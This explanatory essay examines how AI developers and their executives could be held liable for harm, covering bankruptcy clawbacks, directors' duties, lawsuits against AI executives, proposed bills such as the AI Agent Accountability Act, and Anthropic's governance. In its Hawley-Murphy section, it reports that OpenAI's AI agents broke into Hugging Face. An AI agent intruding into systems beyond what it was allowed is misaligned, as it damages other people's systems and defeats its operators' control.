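The Supreme Court rejected the plan in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) by five votes to four. It held that a bankruptcy court can't end victims' claims against people who are not bankrupt themselves unless the victims consent. Purdue could still settle its own claim that the Sacklers had drained the company, but a victim's claim that a Sackler had helped mislead doctors belonged to the victim.

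The dissenting judges feared that victims would lose the money they had been promised, but the Sacklers then offered more. In November 2025, a judge approved a new settlement of about $7.4 billion. The Sacklers pay up to $6.5 billion of it over 15 years, and Purdue pays the rest. More than $850 million is for individual victims, and anyone who refuses the deal can still sue the family.

Creditors can therefore use the threat of lawsuits to recover money that was taken out before the look-back periods began. But $6.5 billion is only about 59 percent of what the family took out. The payments are also spread over 15 years, so they are worth less than $6.5 billion paid today, and the family has had years to earn returns on the money.

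Founders who sold shares to outside investors would be in a stronger position than the Sacklers, because a bankruptcy trustee couldn't claim that the money had come from the company. Victims would have to prove that the founders were personally at fault.

### FTX and its stake in Anthropic

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, admitted letting his trading firm, Alameda Research, borrow money from the exchange. Entrepreneur's *A Complete Failure of Corporate Control* describes the first account by John Ray, the bankruptcy specialist who took over. Ray said that staff had requested payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with emojis, and that company money had bought homes for employees and advisers.

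FTX's new managers found that about $3.2 billion had gone to its founders and senior staff in payments and loans, mostly from Alameda. About $2.2 billion of it went to Bankman-Fried and $587 million to Nishad Singh, the head of engineering. Ray's first filing had listed loans of $1 billion to Bankman-Fried and $543 million to Singh. The $3.2 billion excludes the more than $240 million spent on property in the Bahamas.

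FTX was only three years old and most of these payments were recent, so the two-year federal period covered them. The company sued Bankman-Fried and three other former executives, and prosecutors also seized assets. Bankman-Fried and a co-founder had borrowed from Alameda to buy shares in Robinhood, a stockbroker, and the shares brought in about $606 million.

Most of FTX's customers are getting back about 119 percent of what their accounts were worth on the day it went bankrupt. This recovery is extraordinary, and only a small part of it came from insiders. FTX also owned start-up shares and cryptocurrencies that had risen sharply in value, and a federal regulator agreed to let customers collect first. The 119 percent figure overstates the customers' gain, because the court valued a bitcoin at about $16,900, its price at the time of the collapse. By the time the court approved the plan in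 October 2024, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000.

One of FTX's best investments was in Anthropic. Rajesh reports in *Anthropic envisage une liste de fonds souverains* that FTX had invested $500 million and still held 7.84 percent of the company in early 2024, when a judge allowed it to sell the stake. FTX sold it in two parts for $884 million and $452 million, or about $1.3 billion in total.

The 2024 sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic looks very costly in hindsight. Even if later share issues had halved the stake, it would have been worth about $59 billion at Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, several times what FTX owed its customers. But nobody could count on that in 2024, and the managers' job was to repay people who had already waited more than a year.

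Creditors of a failed AI developer could not expect the same luck. AI shares would probably fall around the time of the bankruptcy, so the developer's other investments would be worth least when its creditors needed them.

### Directors' duties near insolvency

A trustee can also sue the directors who approved a payment. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other American companies, a company may not buy back shares if this would leave its assets worth less than its debts plus its stated capital. Directors who approve an unlawful buyback or dividend, even through negligence, can be personally liable for repaying it for up to six years, compared with two years for fraudulent transfers under federal law. But suing the directors this way doesn't help if the company was solvent when it paid.

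In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors can't sue directors directly for breach of duty, even once the company is insolvent. Insolvency only lets them sue on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. Creditors once had more protection, because from the 1820s American judges treated the managers of an insolvent company as holding its assets in trust for the people it owed.

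The court reasoned that creditors can protect themselves through contracts and bankruptcy law. *Bankruptcy Hardball* (Jared Ellias and Robert Stark, 2020) argues that this was a mistake (reprinted in da Silva, Ellias and colleagues, *Corporate Governance and Bargaining in the Shadow of Bankruptcy*, 2024). Its main example is PetSmart, a pet-supply chain that owed about $9 billion and whose bonds were trading as if it were insolvent. PetSmart's board moved nearly $2 billion out of creditors' reach, including about $900 million for shareholders. The price of the bonds then rose, apparently because bondholders had feared something worse.

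Ellias and Stark both worked for creditors in some of the disputes they describe, and easy credit also gave companies more power over lenders in those years. Their argument still applies more strongly to accident victims, who could not negotiate a contract, than to the lenders they write about.

Restoring a duty to creditors would be complicated because creditors can want different things. Ellias and Stark give the example of a company worth $100 that owes $100 to secured lenders and $50 to unsecured lenders. It can take a gamble with an even chance of leaving it worth $200 or $10. The secured lenders would oppose the gamble because the company can already repay them in full, while the unsecured lenders would favor it because they get nothing unless it succeeds.

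| Average received | No gamble | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | $100 | $55 |
| Unsecured creditors | $0 | $25 |
| Shareholders | $0 | $25 |

Unsecured creditors gain as much from the gamble as shareholders do. People already harmed by an AI system would usually be unsecured creditors too, so they might want a bankrupt developer to rush out a profitable new model to pay their claims. A duty to existing creditors would not protect the people that model might hurt.

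Recovery also depends on who investigates. Da Silva and colleagues report that boards claimed to have independent directors in 48 percent of Chapter 11 cases in 2019, up from under 4 percent in 2004. Specialist bankruptcy directors investigated claims against the old shareholders in 44 percent of 78 cases in which they served. Such directors may know more about bankruptcy than the rest of the board, but they sometimes have to investigate the people who chose them.

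### Longer look-backs, reserves and priority for victims

Congress could give bankruptcy trustees longer to challenge payments by companies that do hazardous work, including AI developers. It already gives them ten years when people hide money from creditors in trusts that benefit themselves. A ten-year period would have covered nearly all the money in the Purdue case.

A longer period would leave people who had done nothing wrong uncertain for years about whether they could keep their money. An engineer who sold $1 million of shares back to a developer and bought a house with the money might have to repay it nine years later. Limiting the rule to directors, senior officers and large shareholders would avoid most such cases. But a longer period alone would not recover the $600 billion in the launch example, because the company was solvent when it paid. Congress would also have to change the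 test, for instance by letting trustees recover large payments to insiders whenever the company later can't pay its victims.

Limiting payouts to shareholders would keep the money in the company from the start. Regulators already restrict dividends and buybacks at banks whose capital falls too low. The Stop Wall Street Looting Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren first introduced in 2019, would have stopped investment firms from taking dividends for two years after buying a company. A rule could bar AI developers from paying dividends or buying back shares until they had set aside a reserve for victims.

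A company can't spend money it holds in reserve on research or safety. A small developer might never be able to afford a reserve, which would protect the largest companies from competition. AI founders have received most of their money from outside investors, so a limit on company payouts would barely affect them.

Law professors, including David Leebron in 1991, have proposed paying accident victims before lenders. American law already gives priority to one small group of victims. When a drunk driver goes bankrupt, the people the driver injured rank ahead of ordinary unsecured creditors. Canada's Supreme Court went further in 2019, ruling that a bankrupt oil company, Redwater Energy, had to use its assets to clean up its old wells before paying its bank.

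Giving the town priority over the bank would change how Ana's lenders behave. The town now gets about $2 million for its $50 million of damage. With priority, it would get all $5 million of the company's assets, so the bank would have a reason to ask about the safety valve. The valve cuts the chance of a leak by one percentage point. Ana and her creditors together now lose about $1.96 million in a leak, so the valve is worth at most $19,600 to them. If the town had priority, it would be worth $50,000 to them. They would still refuse to buy a valve that cost $100,000, even though it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm.

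The bank would also charge Ana more for her loan, and careful companies would pay more too if lenders couldn't tell them apart from careless ones. In 1996, Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried suggested a compromise in which secured lenders would keep priority for only part of what they are owed.

Even if victims were paid first in a bankruptcy, AI developers could avoid much of the effect by leasing their equipment. IBTimes UK puts Anthropic's equipment-leasing commitment with Broadcom at $161.2 billion. Leased chips normally belong to another company, so they wouldn't be part of Anthropic's estate in a bankruptcy, and victims might have no claim on the most valuable machines it used.

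## When executives answer personally for harm

A bankruptcy trustee can't recover some of an executive's money, such as the proceeds of shares sold to outside investors. Victims can reach that money only by showing that the executive is personally liable. The rest of this section mostly covers harm to the public, since investors and lenders can also rely on contracts and securities law.

American law holds corporate officers liable for wrongs they commit, order or take part in, but not simply for holding office. Suppose a pipe bursts at Ana's factory because a contractor welded it badly and nobody told her. The company may owe the town damages, but Ana doesn't. If she had ordered staff to switch off a leak alarm because it kept stopping production, the town could sue her personally. Limited liability would not protect her savings, because it shields shareholders from the company's debts,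 and the town would be suing her over her own order.

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the board of a housing association made a woman disconnect outdoor lights she had put up after a burglary, and an intruder then attacked her at home. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally because she alleged that they knew of the danger and carelessly failed to deal with it. An AI executive who reads an alarming test report and approves the launch anyway might be in a similar position. But dozens of people may contribute to a launch decision, so victims could struggle to prove whose mistake caused the harm.

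### Piercing the veil and the duty of oversight

Victims can also ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the company's separate existence and collecting from its owners. Courts do this when an owner has treated the company's money as their own, or kept almost no money in the company, and it would be unjust to leave the victim unpaid. Ana would be at risk if she paid her mortgage from the company's account.

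Robert Thompson examined about 1,600 American cases in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991). Courts had pierced the veil in about 40 percent of them, but never at a publicly traded company. Victims of a listed AI developer with audited accounts and thousands of outside shareholders would have little hope of piercing the veil.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware case. They must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious dangers in the business and must not knowingly ignore warnings. In 2023 a Delaware court held that officers have this duty too.

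The duty matters most when a board has paid no attention to the company's main danger. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and didn't regularly discuss food safety, so in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case proceed, and it later settled for $60 million. A board that discusses a dangerous AI model and wrongly decides to launch it is in a much better legal position, because bad judgment alone doesn't breach the duty.

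Victims get nothing when shareholders sue directors on a company's behalf, because the directors owe their duty to the company. After two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed and killed 346 people, shareholders brought such a suit against Boeing's directors. It settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The families of the dead had to bring separate claims.

### How the cost returns to the company

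| Protection | What it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Damages for carelessness | Claims by injured outsiders, and bad faith |
| Indemnification | Legal fees, and often damages and settlements | Bad faith, and a company that has run out of money |
| Directors' and officers' insurance | Legal fees, damages and settlements up to a limit | Proven fraud, and often bodily injury |

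Since 1986, Delaware has let companies put a clause in their charters that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness. In 2022, the state extended part of this protection to senior officers. The clause only blocks claims by shareholders and the company, so it wouldn't stop the town from suing Ana.

Indemnification is a company's promise to pay the legal costs and damages of its directors and officers. Delaware allows it when the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. If a founder with 3.2 percent of Anthropic owed victims $100 million and the company paid, the founder would bear only about $3.2 million of it, through a fall in the value of their shares.

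Insurance covers many of the remaining claims, including some that the company itself is not allowed to pay. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal fees from their own pockets. Executives are more exposed than outside directors because they make more of the decisions.

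These protections are weakest after a catastrophe. If the company is bankrupt, its promise to indemnify an executive is a debt it can't pay in full. All the directors and officers share the insurance limit, and their lawyers' bills may use up much of it. Policies for directors commonly exclude bodily injury because general liability policies are supposed to cover it, but some general liability policies now exclude AI.

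Personal liability could therefore cost an executive everything in the launch example. That still wouldn't deter someone who values every dollar equally, because only a potential loss of about $91 billion would. But it could deter someone who dreads ruin. Assuming, as before, that each doubling of wealth is worth the same, an executive with $280 million outside the company would wait if a disaster was certain to bring a judgment that left them with less than about $64 million.

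The victims' chance of winning matters as much as the amount of the judgment. If they had an even chance, the judgment would have to leave the executive with less than about $15 million, and if they had one chance in five, with less than $180,000.

### Lawsuits that name AI executives

No court has yet decided that the head of an AI developer must personally pay for harm caused by a model. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was one of the first cases to raise the question. It named Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including product liability claims. A settlement ended the case in January 2026, before any court ruled on whether the founders were at fault.

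In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide and name Sam Altman as a defendant. They allege that Altman moved up the launch of the GPT-4o model and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing. OpenAI denies causing the death and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help. No court appears to have ruled on Altman's personal liability.

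The claim against Altman rests on his own alleged actions, as the law requires. To win, the parents would have to show that he made the decision, that it was careless, and that more testing would probably have prevented their son's death. The last point may be the hardest to prove.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. International Business Times Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists counts of deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, the state alleges that OpenAI's own documents had included warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled safety staff. ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues*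 reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to safeguards such as parental controls and age detection.

These are allegations, and the case is at an early stage. A federal judge returned it to the Florida courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He is also conducting a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's possible role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

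Unlike the shareholder liability that Hansmann and Kraakman proposed, lawsuits like these could reach Altman even though he owns no direct equity in OpenAI.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hacking laws generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that intent or knowledge is hard to prove against a company that had no idea what its agent was doing.

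On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. According to a summary by MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the bill would apply federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers could face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

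The sponsors describe the bill differently. Murphy says it would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Before the announcement, Hawley wrote that he wanted "to make the corporations liable for the actions of their agents", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

The summary fits Hawley's description better. It covers operators and developers and includes no separate offense for executives. A company can't go to prison, so to carry out Murphy's threat, prosecutors would have to show that a particular person was the operator or developer, or helped commit the crime. That could be easier to show for an engineer who left out a safeguard than for the chief executive who set the deadline.

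Even so, "had reason to know" is a demanding standard for developers. The makers of the most advanced models test them for hacking ability, so they know the models can hack. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced. Dickinson Wright was still discussing it as a proposal on November 9, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

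Other recent bills target companies. One by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hawley's GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved unanimously in April 2026, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

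### Proposals to punish executives

The economist Dean Baker, writing on the progressive news site Common Dreams, argues that criminal liability is the simplest way to make AI executives careful. He compares executives who press ahead without safeguards to drunk drivers. He expects little from the federal Justice Department but thinks state prosecutors would have plenty of cases, for example if an AI system hacked a city's traffic controls and caused fatal crashes.

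Police can arrest a drunk driver before a crash. A similar rule that let authorities act against AI executives before any harm occurred could work even for disasters so large that nobody could pay for the damage or survive to sue. But drivers know the legal limit for alcohol, and nobody has set an equivalent for AI models. Without one, executives might not find out whether their safeguards were good enough until a jury decided.

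Tsetis (2026), in the *Fortune* essay *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, proposes penalties for leaders who knew about serious risks and released a dangerous system anyway, ignored or underfunded their safety teams, or hid problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, and he now invests in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would cover leaders of companies he partly owns.

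American law already has a crime of this kind for hazardous waste. Someone who breaks certain waste rules and knowingly puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury can go to prison for up to 15 years, even if that person is not harmed. Prosecutors would struggle to show imminent danger from an AI model with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster at some unknown date, so a law for AI would need different wording.

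In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes strict liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence, with criminal charges for individuals in some cases. A company could return to ordinary liability by building a weaker or more limited system, or by showing that its system was safe and controllable. Aguirre argues that lawsuits take years and usually end in fines too small to matter to these companies, so executives should be liable as well.

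Aguirre doesn't think liability is enough. He would also let judges halt dangerous work immediately and have regulators license advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Under such a law, prosecutors would need a workable definition of superintelligence, though they wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault for an accident.

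### The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed

In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published reports on safety and transparency and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

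OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. It also said bills like this help avoid a patchwork of state rules and move the country toward a national standard. Anthropic opposed the bill.

A national standard would be easier for companies to follow, but it doesn't require a liability shield. The shield would mostly remove negligence claims, which currently give developers a good reason to run the standard tests. It would also create an odd threshold, since a careless developer could owe damages for injuring 99 people but nothing for injuring 100.

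In the launch example, launching instead of waiting would add $100 billion to the value of a company that was completely shielded and kept its value after a disaster. Without the shield, its owners gain $81.8 billion on average by launching. The shield would therefore strengthen an incentive to launch that is already too strong.

The bill does not appear to have passed before the legislature's regular session ended in May. It will lapse if it is still pending when a new legislature takes office in January 2027.

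### British banks and named managers

Britain has tried to settle in advance whom to blame when a financial company fails. After the 2008 crisis, investigators often found that nobody at the top of a failed bank was clearly responsible for the decisions that had ruined it. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name someone responsible for such decisions, and it now covers most financial companies.

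The process starts with a list of important jobs, such as chief executive, head of risk and head of technology. Regulators must approve each person before they take one of these jobs. The company then gives the regulator a signed statement of that person's responsibilities, and a bank must also provide a map showing how everyone's responsibilities fit together.

When the company breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that part of the business. It then has to show that the manager did not take the steps a reasonable person in the job would have taken. If it succeeds, it can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. Britain planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that idea before the regime began.

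An AI developer could make one person responsible for testing models, another for protecting them from theft and another for approving their release. An executive would then find it harder to claim that handling a safety warning had been someone else's job.

British regulators have punished very few managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former technology chief of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system. The botched move in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts.

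Britain also created a crime for senior bankers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, but nobody has been convicted of it. The regime may still be working despite the small number of cases, because managers might be behaving better to avoid punishment. About 95 percent of those surveyed for a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority said that the regime had improved behavior, but people rarely tell their regulator that its rules don't work.

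In Britain, a financial company may not pay a fine that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on an employee or director, or take out insurance against it. American law has a similar ban on paying the fines of executives who bribe foreign officials. A law that fines AI executives would need such a ban too, or their companies would probably pay the fines.

### The Park doctrine

American prosecutors can win a conviction against an executive for a food or medicine violation without proving that the executive knew about it. The rule is named after John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in an Acme warehouse in Philadelphia in 1970 and in another in Baltimore in 1971. The government wrote to Park about the Baltimore warehouse, and he relied on a vice president to deal with it. Inspectors still found signs of rodents when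 they returned in March 1972.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction, for which he had been fined $250. Prosecutors had to show that the company had broken the law, that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. An executive can escape conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

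A first offense can now bring up to a year in prison, but prosecutors have used the doctrine only occasionally, and most executives have avoided jail. Three Purdue executives pleaded guilty in 2007 over the marketing of OxyContin, paid $34.5 million between them and received probation. Two owners of an Iowa egg company, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each got three months in jail after a 2010 salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill.

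The doctrine applies to dietary supplements, so it is probably part of the law that Tsetis says kept him awake at night. His proposal for AI is more lenient because it would punish only executives who knew about the risk.

Prosecutors couldn't use the Park doctrine against an AI executive today just because a model had caused harm. The company must first have broken a specific law that makes its officers responsible for the violation, as a food company does when it keeps food in a filthy warehouse. The British regime also depends on there being rules that a company can break. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe. Neither the Park doctrine nor the British regime would fit that policy.

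### Evidence from New England bankers

The best evidence on whether managers are more careful when their own money is at risk comes from a change in nineteenth-century marriage law. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers could owe money personally if their banks failed.

Under the old rules, much of a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it. New laws let wives keep their property separate, but generally applied only to later marriages. Suppose two bankers each have $10,000, and each marries a woman with $10,000. If their banks failed, the one who married under the old law could lose $20,000, and the other only $10,000.

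Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing bad loans instead of admitting losses. When a long depression began in 1873, they lost more capital and deposits. Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that the extra risk brought more investment to the surrounding counties.

The bankers did not choose when their state would change its law, so the study is more convincing than a simple comparison of careful and careless bankers. It also isolates the effect of personal wealth better than most studies of pay. However, like the studies of double liability, it concerns the financial collapse of small local banks, where the possible losses were not far larger than the managers' own wealth.

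### The case against personal liability

Personal liability could make executives too cautious. Suppose a new model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident. The expected harm is $1 million, so the model is worth releasing. But an executive who would go to prison after any accident might hold it back, since they would get only a small share of the benefits. The New England study is mildly reassuring on this point, but a county's investment is a poor guide to the value of a new AI model. Limiting punishment to people who ignored serious warnings would avoid most of the problem.

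However, a rule that punishes executives only for problems they knew about gives them a reason to avoid finding out. Tsetis expects personal liability to make leaders ask about problems early. It could equally make them prefer spoken warnings to written ones, or tell staff to bring problems to the lawyers first. Park's approach is better here, because an executive with the authority to prevent a violation can't escape liability by staying ignorant.

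Executives might also hide accidents, which would be especially harmful while people are still learning how AI agents go wrong. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Chris Painter, who heads the AI evaluation group METR, asked developers to share more about such incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days and it wasn't a crime. As a compromise, a law for AI could likewise reduce penalties for executives who report accidents promptly, and increase them for those who conceal accidents.

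The person who answers for a failure may also be the wrong one. Regulators fined only one individual at TSB, the technology chief, even though the bank's board had approved the move to the new system. A developer could appoint a safety officer with little power and let them take the blame. Britain reduces this danger by approving managers in advance and publishing rules about which jobs must carry which responsibilities. Regulators would still have to check that the person responsible for a launch could stop it.

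Some careful people might refuse to lead an AI developer if they could go to prison, leaving the job to people who underestimate the danger. This would worsen the selection problem Trout describes, in which the most confident developers already tend to win. Tsetis says that legal responsibility didn't stop him from building a successful company, but his experience doesn't show whether it deterred others. Still, food and drug companies have continued to find chief executives in the fifty years since Park's conviction. AI developers pay much better, so they could probably find willing executives too.

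The hardest problem is proving fault when a model does something nobody expected. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at an October 2026 discussion in Washington warned against assuming a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. In the Hugging Face attack, investigators would need to know who designed the test environment, who was monitoring the agents and how quickly those people acted. A chief executive might not have been involved in any of this.

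Aguirre proposes making developers liable without proof of fault, because AI systems are so hard to understand. That is reasonable when the penalty is money paid by a company, but imprisoning a person for an accident they could not have foreseen is much harder to justify.

Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by punishing false statements about safety. Before each launch, the chief executive would have to certify that the company had finished its planned tests and disclosed the results to a regulator. To convict, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the certificate was false, but they wouldn't have to explain why the model behaved as it did.

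The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes chief executives answer personally for their companies' accounts. Those who knowingly certify a false financial report can get up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they do it willfully. But prosecutions can fail. The first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, said that his subordinates had hidden a $2.7 billion fraud from him. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

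## Who can overrule the people in charge

Lawsuits and prosecutions usually come after the harm. A board of directors can act earlier, by ordering the chief executive to hold back a model and dismissing them if they refuse. The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them, as Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains.

A board can fire an executive who holds most of the shareholder votes, but the executive may be able to reverse the decision. Suppose Ana sells 45 percent of her shares and adds two outside directors to her board. On Monday they fire her for refusing to buy the safety valve. Ana still has 55 percent of the votes, so she replaces both directors on Tuesday, and the new board rehires her on Wednesday.

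Selling more shares wouldn't necessarily make Ana easier to fire. Most of what the directors know about the factory comes from her, so they may never hear about the valve. And if her chemists would follow her to a rival, firing her could leave the company with nobody able to run the factory.

### Anthropic's founders, trust and employees

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of them, and the founders and public shareholders elect the other three, according to The Straits Times. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those three.

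The trust can't fire Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trust's four directors would have to outvote the other three to remove him. If they refused, the trustees could replace them and try again.

The trust loses its four-to-three majority on the board if one of its seats is empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the board had split three to three over a launch, he would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could fix this by filling the seat.

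The founders decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Their jointly owned company, Founder LLC, holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, Financial Express reports, so any four of the seven can outvote all the other shareholders combined. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders could deadlock if one left and the other six divided evenly.

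Lichtenberg also reports that a founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in shareholder votes. The founders could therefore donate 80 percent, as they promised, without giving up control. Four of them could then control the company's shareholder votes while together owning only a little over 1 percent of the company.

The founders' share has no expiry date and ends only if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. The Straits Times says that successors count as well. Once the share is gone, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Public shareholders would then have to win elections in more than one year to replace most of the directors they can elect.

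Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which let them vote on a few special matters but give them no claim on profits. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust can restrain the founders only while a good part of the staff sides with it.

Each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most influence to people who have given up some of their own gains, although they may still want their donations to be large. The employees also work for the founders and might find it hard to vote against them. The Class E shares disappear when the founders' share does, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

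Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend a company's board candidates. It exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. The effect is probably small, because the trust chooses its own directors. Anthropic's audit and compensation committees have only independent directors.

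### The case for founder control

The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic argues that this mission will sometimes require it to give up money, and that ordinary investors might not allow this. As examples, it cites limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and choosing not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

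Anthropic's leaders made both decisions without the founders' share. The first draft of the prospectus did not include it and left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). So Anthropic could turn down business without giving its founders extra votes. But it was private then and could choose its investors. Now that anyone can buy its shares, the founders may reasonably want protection from a hostile shareholder who cares only about next year's profit.

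Founders are not always more cautious than investors, although the argument assumes they will be. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes. For years, some shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, The Straits Times reports. Investors with more votes might have forced a change sooner.

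Founder control has become common in new technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But founders of very promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, so those votes may not have caused the higher returns, and share prices don't measure harm to outsiders.

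Critics doubt that the trust acts as a check on the founders on safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus.

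Trustees with no background in AI safety could hire people who have one, but they may have more trouble finding out about a problem in time. The trust has a right to advance notice of some important board actions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). That notice helps only if those actions include a risky launch and someone tells the trustees why it is risky.

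### Who can enforce a public mission

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Under Delaware law, those shareholders need to own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares.

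A well-funded safety charity could afford to meet that second threshold, which comes to about 15,900 Anthropic shares at $126 each. Winning in court would be much harder, because judges defer to directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. Under Delaware law, a director's own shares do not by themselves create a conflict over this balancing. A director whose shares could gain millions of dollars from a launch can therefore vote for it and still get the court's deference.

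McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that benefit corporations can use the public interest as a pretext while pursuing profit. A company can also drop the status. In a law review article, Fan and Nguyen link xAI's original structure as a public benefit corporation to concern about AI safety, but the company had dropped the status by May 2024.

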